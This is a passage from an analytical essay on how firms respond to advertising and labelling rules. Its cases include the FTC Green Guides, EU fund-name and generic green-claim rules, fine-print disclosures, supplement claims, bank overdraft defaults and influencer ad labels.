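The most useful evidence on the early Green Guides comes from the label audits that Starek praised in Brussels. Robert Mayer, Jason Gray-Lee and Debra Scammon of the University of Utah ran them with Brenda Cude of the University of Illinois. According to the FTC's *Request for Comment Concerning Environmental Marketing Guides* (1995), they examined brands in 16 supermarket product categories, in five parts of the country, every six months from September 1992 to September 1994. The first audit is a rough baseline, because the FTC had issued the Guides at the end of July 1992 and firms had probably printed most of the labels before they could react.

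Besides the phrases listed in the Guides, the auditors tracked certification by outside bodies and "green" brand names with words like "enviro," "eco" and "natural." A firm might use these to suggest a claim that it could no longer make directly. The FTC's description of the audit doesn't mention pictures or colors.

Starek (1995) reported in *The FTC's Environmental Marketing Guides* that, under the guides, more labels gave an exact percentage of recycled content, and claims of source reduction were clearer about what the maker was comparing the product with. Claims that a product was degradable virtually disappeared from products that end up in landfills but continued on products that go down the drain, where Starek considered them appropriate.

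"Recyclable" claims improved much less. Two years after the FTC issued the Guides, most still lacked an appropriate qualification, and the qualifications firms did add were weaker than the wording the FTC had suggested.

One likely reason is that a proper qualification weakens a recyclability claim more than a recycled-content claim. "Contains 30% recycled fiber" still sounds good, but a warning that few towns collect the package removes most of the claim's appeal. Recyclable packaging was also the most popular kind in a packaging industry group's consumer survey, where 44% put it first, compared with 22% for less packaging and 21% for recycled packaging. So firms seem to have complied least where the unqualified claim appealed most to consumers, although comparing a few claim types can't prove that this was the reason. The same group's research suggested that some of the FTC's recommended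 wordings didn't make it clear that recycling programs were limited, so even a firm that followed the advice might have misled some buyers.

Environmental claims also became more common over the two years, and the number on the fronts of packages rose by more than a third. Firms may have replaced restricted words with other claims. A trash bag labeled "degradable" in 1992 might have been labeled "made with recycled plastic" in 1994. But the second claim may well be true, and it leads shoppers to believe something different from the first.

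Commenters in the FTC's 1996 review generally agreed that the number of environmental claims had not fallen and that degradable claims for landfill products were now rare, according to the Federal Register. Their agreement is weaker confirmation of the Utah and Illinois audits than it appears, because the FTC had published both findings when it asked for comments. Some commenters also complained that products were still labeled "environmentally safe" and "environmentally friendly" without qualification. The Guides had listed exactly this kind of claim, so those labels violated the Guides rather than working around them.

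### Specific claims that still mislead

Specific claims can also mislead, although the auditors counted greater specificity as progress. In 1994 the FTC settled a case against Mr. Coffee, which had claimed that its paper coffee filters came from a "chlorine-free process." The maker had switched from bleaching with elemental chlorine to bleaching with a chlorine compound, and the FTC alleged that the new process still released a significant amount of the same harmful by-products. "Chlorine-free process" is more exact than "environmentally friendly," and it would probably have done better in an audit of wording.

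A dispute over "No CFCs" labels shows how hard it can be to decide whether a true claim deceives. American aerosol products had not contained CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, since 1978. At a workshop recorded in the FTC's *Environmental Guideline Review* (1995), a chemical products trade association cited polls in which 86% of people in 1991 and 74% in 1994 wrongly thought most aerosols still contained CFCs. The association argued that the label corrected this error.

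Cude, the Illinois auditor, thought the polls supported the opposite conclusion. A shopper who believes all aerosols contain CFCs will take the label to mean this brand is better than the one beside it. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund added that some makers of plastic foam had replaced CFCs with chemicals that still somewhat damaged the ozone layer, and that some aerosols now contained compounds that contribute to smog.

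A representative of the cosmetics industry replied with data from the FTC's own survey. Interviewers had shown 60 people a product labeled "No CFCs" and asked what claims they had seen, and nobody mentioned an environmental claim. This is some evidence that the label didn't mislead many people, but the question was open-ended, so people mentioned only what came to mind. If asked directly, they might still have said that the spray was safe for the air.

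The FTC addressed "free of" claims only in examples until its 2012 revision of the Green Guides, which gave them their own section. Under the revised Guides, a true claim that a product is free of a substance may still be deceptive if the product contains something else that poses a similar risk, or if nobody associates the substance with that kind of product.

Sometimes official guidance is itself the source of a misleading claim. The FTC's 1979 guide for plant nurseries allowed sellers to call a plant "nursery-grown" if it had been dug up in the wild and kept in a nursery for one growing season. This made sense when buyers cared mainly about whether the plant was hardy. Later, some buyers wanted to avoid wild plants to protect the species, and the approved wording hid where the plants came from. The FTC removed the exception after an environmental group, with the nursery industry's support,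 petitioned against it. The wording had become deceptive without any evasion by sellers, because buyers' concerns had changed.

### Words that the Guides left out

The FTC did not revise the Green Guides between 1998 and 2012. In *Advertisers' Adherence to the FTC's Green Guides*, an undergraduate study at the University of Arkansas, Muse (2010) compared full-page environmental advertisements from 1996–1998 and 2006–2008 in *National Geographic*, *Audubon*, *Sierra* and *People Weekly*. The later advertisements contained more claims that the Guides didn't cover, and their claims were less likely to carry qualifications that the Guides would accept.

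Displacement would increase the number of unlisted claims, but an unchanged list will also miss more claims over time even if no firm tries to avoid it. For example, the FTC's original eight categories did not include carbon offsets or renewable energy, so an honest advertisement for wind power in 2007 would have added to the count. Muse measured whether the Guides covered a claim, not whether the claim misled anyone.

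Displacement does not explain the decline in qualifications well, because a firm that switches to unlisted words to stay out of trouble has no reason to become careless with the listed ones. It seems more likely that advertisers were paying less attention to the Guides. Muse describes regulation as stringent in the earlier period and less so in the later one, which would explain the drop in attention, though much else in environmental advertising changed over those ten years.

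In 2012, the FTC responded to some of these claims by adding sections on carbon offsets, certifications and seals, "free-of" claims, non-toxic claims, renewable energy and renewable materials. It also advised marketers not to make unqualified claims of general environmental benefit, because they were very unlikely to be able to substantiate everything a reasonable person might take such claims to mean.

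The revision still left out "organic," "sustainable" and "natural." The Department of Agriculture already had rules on organic farm products. For other uses of the three words, the FTC had too little evidence of what people thought they meant to give general advice.

The FTC's *Environmentally Friendly Products* page lists an action against the retailer Truly Organic, which the agency accused of misleading consumers about its products. "Sustainable" has become common in clothing advertisements. Kennedy, in *"Restyling" the FTC Green Guides*, argues that the Guides don't deal adequately with misleading claims in the fashion industry, including sustainability claims. That is a good reason to extend the Guides' list, but it isn't evidence that clothing firms chose the word because the FTC had left it out. They may have chosen it because customers liked it.

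The FTC began another review of its Green Guides on December 20, 2022, by asking for comments, according to Truth in Advertising's *Green Guides Review* (2023). In August 2026, the policy tracker Net Zero Compare still listed 2012 as the date of the latest revision.

### Rules for the names of investment funds

Researchers can look much more closely at how firms respond to Europe's rules on fund names, because they can check what each fund owns and funds must notify their shareholders of important changes.

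The rules concern words related to environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Between 2019 and mid-2024, the share of the EU's standard investment funds with such a word in their names rose from 5% to 15%, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2025). Fund managers had a clear motive for adding these words. ESMA's *Fund names* (2025) examined whether adding an ESG word to a fund's name attracts investors, and ESMA (2026) reports that funds that did this received 9% more inflows, or 16% more when the word was environmental. Some of this may reflect extra marketing when a fund takes a new name, but even part of a 9% gain would be substantial.

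ESMA published guidelines in May 2024 and gave existing funds until May 21, 2025 to comply. The guidelines divide the words into three groups and set conditions for each. A manager can keep a word by meeting its conditions, so the guidelines restrict the words without banning them.

| Words in the name | Main conditions | Funds in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Social, governance and "transition" words | At least 80% of investments serve the fund's environmental or social aims; no companies involved in controversial weapons or tobacco, or that violate international standards of business conduct | 425 |
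| Environmental words (including "ESG" itself) and "impact" | The same, and no companies that earn more than a set share of revenue from fossil fuels | 2,472 |
| "Sustainable" and related words | The same as for environmental words, and at least half of the fund in sustainable investments | 1,062 |

A "transition" fund must also show a clear and measurable path to transition, and an "impact" fund must show a positive and measurable impact. The fossil fuel limits exclude a company that earns at least 1% of its revenue from coal, 10% from oil or 50% from gas, and another limit covers electricity from high-emission sources. So a fund called "Europe ESG" cannot own a company that earns a fifth of its revenue from oil, but the guidelines no longer prevent this if the manager renames the fund "Europe Screened."

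ESMA's researchers collected shareholder notices from the 25 largest fund managers in the EU and found 924 funds whose notices referred to the guidelines. About 65% of these funds (600) changed their names. Of those that did, 61% dropped every ESG word and another 21% switched to words with easier conditions, most often from "sustainable" to "ESG." A fund that makes this switch no longer has to keep half its money in sustainable investments, but it must still avoid fossil fuel companies.

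The 65% figure covers only funds that sent a notice, which funds already meeting the conditions had no reason to do, so it doesn't describe ESG funds in general. ESMA cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that about 30% of the funds covered by the guidelines had changed their names since January 2024. InfluenceMap's *EU Fund Names Shift After Implementation of Climate Criteria* similarly found that use of "ESG" and "Sustainability" fell by more than 25%.

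Many managers also changed their funds' investment policies. About 57% of the 924 funds did so, mostly by adding exclusions, as did a third of the funds that changed their names. ESMA points out that some managers may already have been following these exclusions without writing them down, so an updated policy doesn't always mean that the fund's holdings changed.

A fund's choice between the two responses depended partly on what it would have had to sell. For each additional percentage point of its portfolio that broke the fossil fuel limits, a fund was about 1.8 percentage points more likely to change its name. Funds with managers headquartered in the United States were about twice as likely to change their names as other funds with similar holdings. ESMA tested for this difference because of US political hostility to ESG investing.

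Funds with environmental or sustainability words in their names had €17 billion invested above the fossil fuel limits. Name changes alone reduced that amount to €6 billion. Climate Home's *As EU acts to stop greenwash, funds drop climate claims from their names* cites research by the campaign groups Urgewald and Facing Finance, which found that more than half of the funds that dropped environmental words held shares in large fossil fuel companies. By changing their names, these funds could keep those shares.

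The stated aim of the guidelines was to protect investors from exaggerated claims. A fund that owns oil companies and stops calling itself green has complied with the guidelines, as long as its new name doesn't suggest the same thing in other words. The name change would be a way around them if the aim was to make funds sell oil shares.

Funds that kept ESG words in their names cut their holdings above the fossil fuel limits by 40% after ESMA published the guidelines. The guidelines can't explain all of this drop, because EU funds as a whole were reducing these holdings over the same period. Funds that kept the words did sell a larger share than the others, but keeping the name would have been easiest for managers who already intended to sell their oil shares, so some of the difference probably reflects which managers kept it.

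### Do investors read "Screened" as a green claim?

Almost half of the funds that removed all ESG words from their names replaced them with Scored, Screened, Select, Advanced or Committed. The guidelines don't include these words, so using them carries no conditions. The campaign group Finanzwende accused 674 funds of evading climate requirements by renaming themselves. The German title of its report describes "sustainable" turning into "screened." ESMA is more cautious, saying that the new words could be a problem if managers intend them to signal ESG features, and that it will monitor them.

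A listed word became less common and unlisted words became more common, and the timing and the shareholder notices connect this change to the guidelines. This is better evidence of cause than exists for either the gold cigarette packs or the American eco-seals. However, ESMA's study used notices and portfolios, which show what managers did but not what investors think "Screened" means.

The displacement rate depends heavily on how much the new words mislead investors. Suppose all 365 funds that dropped their ESG words had each misled about the same number of investors. If the five new words mislead as many people per fund as the old ones did, the displacement rate is just under 50%. If they mislead half as many, it is just under 25%. If investors see the new words as meaningless jargon, it is zero, and the guidelines eliminated the false beliefs about all of these funds.

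The new names may mislead some investors but not others. "Screened" may accurately describe a fund that leaves out weapons and tobacco companies but keeps oil companies, and a professional investor who reads the fund's documents will know this. "Select" and "Advanced" don't obviously refer to the environment. But a fund renamed from "ESG Screened" to "Screened" may keep its old reputation, much as Marlboro Gold did among people who remembered Marlboro Lights. A customer who finds a "Committed" fund on a list of responsible investments will probably assume that it is committed to responsible investing.

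Researchers could settle much of this by showing several groups of ordinary investors the same fund under different names, such as "Europe ESG," "Europe Screened" and "Europe," and asking each group whether the fund owns oil companies. If people who see "Screened" answer more like those who see "ESG" than like those who see the plain name, the new word still conveys the old claim. Answers from new investors would be the most informative, because they can't come from memories of the fund's former name.

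Inflows could provide a second test. If "Screened" means nothing to investors, funds that adopt it should lose the extra money that an ESG word used to bring in. But a fund might keep attracting money for other reasons, such as low fees, so these funds would need to be compared with funds that dropped the ESG word without replacing it.

Most of the new words came from funds that track an index. When a company renames an index it publishes, the funds that track it often change their names too. A fund manager may therefore have adopted "Screened" without thinking about how to get around the guidelines, and an index company may have made the decision for many funds at once. If so, a regulator could find it easier to persuade a few index companies to choose clearer names than to deal with hundreds of funds.

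### Europe's ban on generic claims

The EU has since restricted vague environmental claims about almost anything sold to consumers. A directive adopted in February 2024 and applicable since September 27, 2026 adds several practices to a blacklist in European consumer law. Authorities do not have to show that a blacklisted practice affected anyone's decision to buy.

According to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), which is guidance and doesn't bind the courts, the ban covers "generic" claims. The directive's examples include "environmentally friendly," "eco-friendly," "green," "nature's friend," "ecological," "climate friendly," "carbon friendly," "energy efficient," "biodegradable," and "biobased," but the ban also covers similar statements that suggest excellent environmental performance.

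A firm can keep using such a phrase in two ways. It can prove excellent performance, for example by earning the EU's official Ecolabel or a recognized national one such as Germany's Blue Angel. The proof has to match the claim, so a firm can't use an Ecolabel to justify calling a product "biodegradable" if the label's criteria for that product don't include biodegradability. Alternatively, the firm can specify what the claim means, clearly and prominently, on the same package, advertisement or web page. The ban covers the generic claim "climate-friendly packaging" by itself, but not the specific claim "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources," which the firm must still be able to support.

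The easiest way for the maker of the invented cleaning spray to follow only the letter of the rule would be to print the explanation in pale gray on the back. The directive blocks this because the explanation must be prominent. The Commission says a firm should generally not make a claim if the package has no room to explain it.

Renaming the spray "Clear Sky" would be a less reliable workaround than under a simple ban on words. A brand name counts as an environmental claim if the average consumer is likely to associate it with the environment, even if the name is a registered trademark. An EU country may also refuse or cancel the trademark. But the Commission says that "green" or "blue" in a name isn't automatically an environmental claim, so authorities will have to argue about individual names.

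The ban restricts pictures least. A generic claim is by definition written or spoken, so a picture of a mountain lake with no environmental words near it cannot be one. The picture can still break the older, more general rule against misleading consumers, but that rule requires a case-by-case judgment, including whether the picture was likely to change what people bought. A seller looking for the safest remaining way to suggest that a product is green therefore has good reason to use images. Adding a written claim or a logo to the picture brings back the risk of breaking the ban.

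The general rule may be easier to enforce than this suggests, because authorities and courts can judge what an average consumer would expect without commissioning a survey. This saves time, but enforcement may then produce little information about what consumers actually believe, which researchers would need to detect displacement.

The directive also covers seals, which firms turned to after the first Green Guides. A firm may display a sustainability label only if a public authority established the label or the label belongs to a certification scheme with independent monitoring. Without this provision, a firm could have put "gentle on the environment" inside a home-made logo, because words on a sustainability label don't count as a generic claim. A firm may still own the scheme that certifies its products, and each scheme sets its own requirements after consulting experts and other interested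 parties. The scheme must be open to other firms and monitored by an independent body, but that body checks only whether products meet the requirements, which might not be demanding.

Firms could also move claims to places the directive doesn't usually cover. It applies to marketing to consumers, so it typically leaves out sustainability reports written for investors. If a firm repeats a sentence from such a report in an advertisement, the directive applies to that sentence.

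It is too early to know which of these things firms are doing, because by early December 2026 the ban had applied for only about ten weeks. Firms had more than two years to prepare, and many probably changed their labels well before September 2026, so comparing labels from August and October would miss most of the effect. A good audit would start with labels from before February 2024 and count the likely substitutes (images, brand names and certified logos) as well as the listed phrases.

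### Firms that stop talking about the environment

Strict rules may also lead firms to stay silent, which some people call "greenhushing." Trellis' *Are the FTC Guidelines Killing Green Marketing*, a column published soon after the 2012 revision of the Green Guides, raised this concern in its title.

The American evidence from the 1990s is mixed. The trade association survey from the 1996 review suggested that the Guides had inhibited environmental claims, but the supermarket audits found that claims became substantially more common between 1992 and 1994. Both findings can be true, because a firm may drop one claim that worries its lawyers and add two others, and the association's members may differ from supermarket brands in general. Still, the audits make it unlikely that the Guides caused a broad retreat from environmental marketing, at least in their first two years. Starek thought that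 clearer rules had made firms more confident about advertising.

The complaints about withheld claims in the 1996 review mostly concerned "recyclable." Several companies said they were holding back claims they considered true. Buyers whose towns collected the package lost a useful fact, but other buyers avoided a misleading claim. A well-worded qualification, which the Guides recommended, would have served both groups.

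Fund names provide a clearer case of lost information. Slightly more than half of the funds that removed their ESG words adopted none of the five new ones, and most of these funds seem to have added no replacement at all. Some may still exclude tobacco and weapons companies, but an investor who cares about tobacco and doesn't mind oil can no longer learn this from the name. The guidelines let such a fund use social and governance words without avoiding fossil fuels, but few funds switched to them. The fund's documents should still contain the information, so the loss mainly affects people who choose by name.

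The European ban on generic claims still lets firms describe modest improvements in specific terms. A firm can print "bottle made from 30% recycled plastic" without an Ecolabel, for example. Large firms with legal departments will probably manage this more easily than small ones, which may decide it is safest not to mention the environment. Researchers can't tell whether this happens by counting labels, because a label with no environmental claim doesn't show whether the product had an improvement to report. They would need to find out which bottles contain recycled plastic and compare how many of their labels mentioned it before and after the ban.

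## Can fine print follow the rules and still mislead?

The European ban on generic green claims lets a firm keep a vague phrase if it adds a prominent explanation. American regulators similarly require fine print to be "clear and conspicuous." Without such a requirement, a firm can make the required words hard to notice, as the maker of the cleaning spray did by printing them in pale gray. On television, it can also choose when the words appear and what distracts viewers from them.

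### One required sentence, two advertisements

Suppose a window company's customers save an average of 25% on their heating and cooling bills, and a few save 47%. Suppose also that a rule requires any television advertisement about savings to include the sentence "The average owner saves about 25% on heating and cooling bills." The company makes two commercials.

In the small-print version, an announcer shouts "Save up to 47%!" while the number fills the screen. The required sentence appears near the end for three seconds, in small white letters over a pale sky, while the announcer reads a phone number. In the spoken version, the announcer reads the required sentence aloud as it appears in large black letters, then adds that a few owners of very drafty houses have saved as much as 47%.

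Both commercials are accurate and contain the sentence, so an inspector who checks only for the words will pass both. But a viewer of the small-print version will probably remember 47%. If the household spends $2,000 a year on heating and cooling, that viewer will expect to save $940 a year, enough for $10,000 worth of windows to pay for themselves in under 11 years. A viewer of the spoken version will expect to save about $500 a year and wait 20 years to recover the price.

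Advertising research supports this guess about what viewers remember. Andrews (2001), in *Message Design Factors and Advertising Disclosures*, reported that people recall a disclosure best when they see and hear it, and recall sound alone better than text alone. Larger type and stronger contrast can also improve recall, and people understand short disclosures better than long ones. Almost all television disclosures used only text, the format people recalled worst.

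### What television advertisers did

In 1990, about a quarter of national television commercials contained disclosures, and none of those disclosures met every guideline in the FTC's clear and conspicuous standard. Hoy and Andrews, in *Adherence of Prime-Time Television Advertising Disclosures*, checked again in 2002. They expected improvement, partly because the FTC had held a workshop on disclosures with the advertising industry's self-regulatory body in 2001. More commercials contained disclosures, but adherence to most of the guidelines had fallen or stayed the same.

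Advertisers who followed only the letter of the rules would add fine print without improving it, but so might advertisers promoting more complicated offers. These counts measure the form of a disclosure and not what viewers believed, so a disclosure that fails one guideline may still inform people.

Hoy and Andrews (2006), in *Entertainment Industry Ratings Disclosures and the Clear and Conspicuous Standard*, studied a week of prime-time commercials for films, music and electronic games. Advertisers presented the letter rating in both sound and text, but the rest of the ratings information, which parents would need to understand the letter, was often incomplete and fell far short of the clear and conspicuous standard.

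Some states defined "clear and conspicuous" partly by how long text stays on screen. Massachusetts and Illinois accepted three seconds in car advertisements if the text met certain font and color requirements, according to *How Ads Should Handle the Truth*, an old trade column from Next TV. At four words a second, a viewer can read 12 words in that time. That is enough for the window company's sentence, but the terms of a car lease might run to 60 words and take 15 seconds to read.

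The FTC has mostly relied on a general description of what consumers should be able to notice and understand. *Preparing for the Advertising Police*, a former FTC official's warning to car dealers, reports that the agency's staff reviewed more than 1,000 magazine and television advertisements in 2014 (Winston, 2014). The FTC then sent letters to more than 60 national advertisers about disclosures that were hard to read or easy to miss (McDowell, Fields and Freeman, 2014). These numbers show that poor fine print was still common among large firms with good lawyers, but they don't give a violation rate, because one counts advertisements and the other counts advertisers.

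### The FTC's test of "up to 47%"

The window example is based on a real advertisement. In a study for the FTC, *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an “Up To” Savings Claim*, Hastak and Murphy (2012) tested three versions of it on 360 homeowners in shopping malls. The first said "PROVEN TO SAVE UP TO 47% ON YOUR HEATING AND COOLING BILLS!" The second omitted "up to." The third kept "up to" and added a box at the bottom saying that the average owner saves about 25%. Each person saw one version, handed it back and answered questions.

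| What people said | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ad promised 47% (no mention of "up to") | 46% | 58% | 37% |
| The ad promised 25%, or 25% on average | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| According to the ad, half or more of users save about 47% | 48% | 41% | 46% |
| "I think users save 45–50% on average" | 40% | 39% | 26% |
| "I think users save 25% on average" | 6% | 7% | 26% |
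| Mean estimate of the average saving | 37% | 38% | 36% |

The words "up to" had little effect. They may have reduced the share of people who read the advertisement as a flat promise of 47%, from 58% to 46%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 115 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from nothing to about 25 percentage points. The words didn't make people any less likely to think that at least half of users save 47%. Today pointed out that the advertisement printed "up to" in the same size and style as the number, so small type can't explain this result.

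The box helped some people. About four times as many estimated the average saving at 25%, and the share who personally thought that all or almost all users save about 47% fell from 26% to 13%. But the mean estimate barely changed, so people who gave other figures probably guessed higher with the box than without it. Most people also missed or forgot the box, and only 30 of the 115 who were shown this version remembered both the box and its figure of 25%.

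Even among the 30 people who remembered the box, 43% still took the ad to mean that half or more of users save about 47%. That could be consistent with an average of 25%, since as many as 53% of owners could save 47%, but only if everyone else saved nothing. It is much more likely that they already believed the large number or didn't work out what the average implied. Thirty people is a small group, but the result suggests that making fine print bigger won't always be enough if the headline stays the same.

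The FTC released the study to support its view that a firm advertising "up to" a certain result should be able to show that consumers are likely to get that result under normal circumstances. The National Advertising Division (NAD), the industry's self-regulatory body, had used a much looser rule of thumb for price comparisons. Under that rule, a store could advertise savings of "up to 75%" if a tenth of the items on offer were that much cheaper, according to JD Supra's *FTC Up To 75% More Likely to Curtail "Up To" Claims*.

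The home improvement chain Lowe's tried to fix a false claim with fine print, according to JD Supra's *NAD Decision on Savings Claims Holds Valuable Lessons*. It had advertised 20% off appliances costing $396 or more, although some had smaller discounts. After a customer complained, it changed the claim to "up to 20% off" and added that ten brands, including Whirlpool, GE, LG and Samsung, were generally limited to 10%. A shopper who wanted a Samsung refrigerator would have had to find the brand in that list to learn that the 20% discount generally didn't apply. The NAD recommended that Lowe's drop the new claim too.

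### "Supports heart health"

U.S. law on dietary supplements approves a particular combination of claim and disclaimer. The FDA must review the evidence before a firm can put a "health claim," which links an ingredient to a disease, on a supplement's label. Firms don't need this review for a "structure/function claim," which describes an ingredient's effect on the normal working of the body, such as "calcium builds strong bones."

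The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that a manufacturer may choose structure/function wording to avoid the approval process and the stricter standard of evidence. So a firm that can't print "prevents heart attacks" can print "supports heart health."

The firm must still have evidence for what it says and notify the FDA within 30 days of first selling the product. According to CHPA's *Understanding Dietary Supplement Claims* (2021), a trade association's guide, the label must also state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product "is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease." This disclaimer can go next to the claim, or elsewhere on the label if an asterisk or similar symbol links the two. The product's name and the context of the claim must not suggest that the product treats a disease.

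Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, tested whether people read the permitted words as a disease claim. They showed each of 2,239 American adults one of four fish oil labels. Large trials have found that fish oil does not prevent heart attacks or strokes, but 53.9% of those who saw a label with no claim thought it was likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack. With "supports heart health" on the label, 62.5% did. Among people who didn't take fish oil, the share rose more, from 43.3% to 56.0%. Regular users, most of whom already believed in its benefits, showed no significant difference.

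In a separate experiment, 2,164 people saw labels for "Viadin H," a supplement the researchers had invented. When the label mentioned the heart, about 40% thought the supplement would reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with 20–23% when it mentioned the brain or cognitive function. Brain-related wording had a similar effect on beliefs about dementia. Some people also thought Viadin H would prevent cancer, so some participants were probably picking answers at random. But the labels made no difference to beliefs about cancer, so random answers don't explain the results for the heart and brain.

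One fish oil label carried an FDA-reviewed claim, "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease," with a qualification in smaller type on the back. This label persuaded 60.3% of people that fish oil was likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack, about the same share as the label with the unreviewed claim "supports heart health." A firm therefore seems to lose little persuasive effect by using the unreviewed wording instead of the reviewed wording. The displacement rate could be lower for an outright claim like "prevents heart attacks," which the experiment didn't test.

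The experiment gives less information about the disclaimer, since Assadourian and colleagues don't say whether their mock labels included it. *Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists' Responsibility in Professional Practice*, a review article, describes a study in which supplements with the disclaimer averaged 7.4 claims, compared with 5.5 for those without it. Structure/function claims trigger the disclaimer, so products with more claims are more likely to need one. This would explain the difference more simply than the disclaimer encouraging firms to claim more.

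The FTC doesn't use the FDA's categories when it judges advertising, so it can treat "supports heart health" in a magazine ad as a disease claim if consumers understand the whole ad that way.

### Firms that test their own designs

Willis argues that firms can defeat almost any disclosure because regulators can control its format but not the situation in which a customer receives it. When AT&T added a clause requiring customers to take disputes to arbitration, it used market testing to design the mailing. Most customers wouldn't open the envelope, and most of those who did wouldn't read past the cover letter, so few would have read the clause however clearly it was written.

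A firm can also give people an easier way to decide than reading the required disclosure. American food packages must carry a table of nutrition facts, but manufacturers added claims to the front of the package, including a "Smart Choices" checkmark on Froot Loops. A shopper who trusts the checkmark has little reason to read the table. Similarly, many people see a link labeled "privacy policy" and assume, without opening it, that the company keeps their data private.

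Regulators may spend years testing a disclosure before they require it, and it then stays the same while firms can test new layouts around it every week. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension*, Willis predicts that firms will "run circles around disclosures when the experiments end," however well the disclosures did in the lab. A firm that clears up its customers' confusion may also lose business to competitors that profit from such confusion.

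Her most detailed case is bank overdrafts. Since 2010, American banks have not been allowed to charge a fee when a cash withdrawal or one-time debit card purchase overdraws an account, unless the customer has agreed in advance to overdraft coverage. Regulators expected most customers to stay with the default of no coverage, as employees tend to stay with the default in a retirement savings plan.

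Banks had good reason to oppose it. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, reports that the median debit card overdraft in 2006 was about $20 and the median fee was $27. For a customer who repays after a week, that fee is equivalent to an annual interest rate of just over 7,000% (27/20 × 365/7). Customers paid an estimated $20 billion in fees on card and cash machine overdrafts in 2009.

The rule let banks decide how to present the choice, and Willis found that they made keeping the default more trouble than leaving it. A bank can do this by raising the question repeatedly until the customer agrees. In her view, such defaults fail when a firm opposes them and has access to customers who find the choice confusing and have no settled preference. Bar-Gill (2024) adds that poor information can itself make a default "slippery," because people opt out without understanding what they are giving up.

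Willis later extended the argument to firms that the authorities have already caught. Enforcement agencies often give these firms detailed instructions for designing their websites, disclosures and sales processes. According to an abstract reprinted in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud*, firms are increasingly able to follow such orders meticulously and still deceive customers. Willis would instead make firms prove that their customers are no longer confused. Her argument that firms can do this is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many do.

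### Disclosures that helped

Some of the best evidence against giving up on disclosures comes from experiments that Willis herself cites. People understood home loans somewhat better when they silently read improved forms developed by the US housing department, but the improvement shrank when the experimenter chatted with them. In a study of online privacy, people protected their information more carefully if they saw a reminder just before deciding what to reveal, but a 15-second delay after the reminder eliminated the effect. Both disclosures worked best without distraction or delay, and a salesperson or web designer can introduce either.

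A test outside the laboratory came when American credit card statements had to start showing the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years. More customers then paid that amount, but researchers couldn't tell whether customers repaid more overall, since some may have lowered their payments to match it.

The overdraft rule may also have done more good than Willis expected. In *Making Consumer Finance Work*, Sarin (2019) used about a decade of data from every bank and zip code in the United States and concluded that the changes in the overdraft market had made consumers better off. Sarin's evidence on the rule's overall effect is stronger, because Willis wrote only three years after the rule took effect.

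Both could still be right about different customers. Suppose 80 of a bank's customers each pay $30 a year in overdraft fees and another 20 each pay $300, for a total of $8,400. If the rule ends the fees for all of the 80 but only five of the 20, the total falls by $3,900, or 46%. That is a large reduction, even though the bank has persuaded three-quarters of its most profitable customers to keep paying.

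Sarin suggests sending customers a text message when they are about to incur a fee. The message is short and arrives just before the decision, so customers don't have to remember a form they signed months earlier. It also leaves the bank less time to distract them, although a bank that sends several marketing messages a day could lead its customers to ignore the fee warning too.

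## What did influencers do when told to label sponsored posts?

A viewer of the window company's commercial at least knows it is a commercial. Advertising is much harder to recognize on Instagram or TikTok, because brands pay influencers (people with a large following on social media) to recommend products in posts that look like their ordinary posts. Regulators in many countries have told influencers to label these posts as advertising.

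An influencer who wants a paid recommendation to seem sincere can use a vague label, put a clear label where few people will see it, or leave the label off. Vague and badly placed labels can comply with the letter of the rule if it doesn't specify wording or position. Leaving the label off plainly violates the rule, and it accounts for most of the hidden advertising that regulators have found in recent audits.

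### Which labels people understand

Britain's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), strongly advises influencers to write "Ad" or "#ad." It also accepts platforms' built-in labels, such as "Paid partnership." The ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025) lists labels the regulator has ruled inadequate, including "affiliate," "aff," "gifted," "prtrip," "brand ambassador," "collab," "partner" and "thank you." Influencers who want to mention a free gift can write "Ad – gifted."

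Germany's Supreme Court took a similar view in 2021. According to *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2024), the court called for unambiguous German words such as "Werbung" or "Anzeige." It did not consider "advertisement" or "collaboration" clear enough for German speakers, and it said influencers should not bury the label among many hashtags.

The ASA also tested what the labels convey. For its *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2025), a research firm showed 1,900 people aged 13 to 64 a mock social media feed. Each person saw four of eight real influencer ads, with different labels, and quickly judged whether each post was an ad.

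| Label | ASA's position | "Definitely an ad" | Same ads with no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AD" at the start of the caption | Recommended | 57% | 49% |
| "Paid partnership" | Accepted | 57% | 49% |
| "#ad" within the caption | Recommended | 55% | 49% |
| "#thanks" | Too vague | 51% | 49% |
| "#gifted" | Too vague | 48% | 49% |
| "Commission paid" (TikTok only) | Accepted | 70% | About 62% |
| A tag of the brand's account | Not a label | 56% | 49% |

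People recognized ads labeled "commission paid" most often, but that label appeared only on the four TikTok ads, which were easier to recognize anyway. They recognized ads labeled "gifted" or "thanks" about as often as ads with no label. An influencer who uses one of those two labels instead of "#ad" therefore keeps nearly all of the benefit of hiding the payment.

Tagging the brand worked about as well as "#ad," but people also tag brands they simply like. The experiment varied the labels only on paid posts, so it can't show whether a tag also makes sincere recommendations look like ads.

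Even the recommended labels left more than four in ten people unsure or mistaken. They helped most when a post didn't look like an ad. Without a label, only 29% of people were sure that a set of travel photos featuring Gap clothes was an ad, and "Paid partnership" raised this to 46%. An enthusiastic video about hair products was recognized as an ad by 82% without a label, and none of the labels made a significant difference. All the labels in the test were visible without tapping "more," but labels on real posts often aren't.

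### Germany's crackdown

In October 2016, Germany's state media authorities announced that existing rules on labeling ads also applied to social media. They told influencers to put a visible hashtag on any post for which a brand had given them money or free products. Fines followed in 2017, including one of more than €10,000 for a fitness YouTuber. Spain had no comparable crackdown, so Ershov and Mitchell used Spanish influencers as a comparison group in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (2025).

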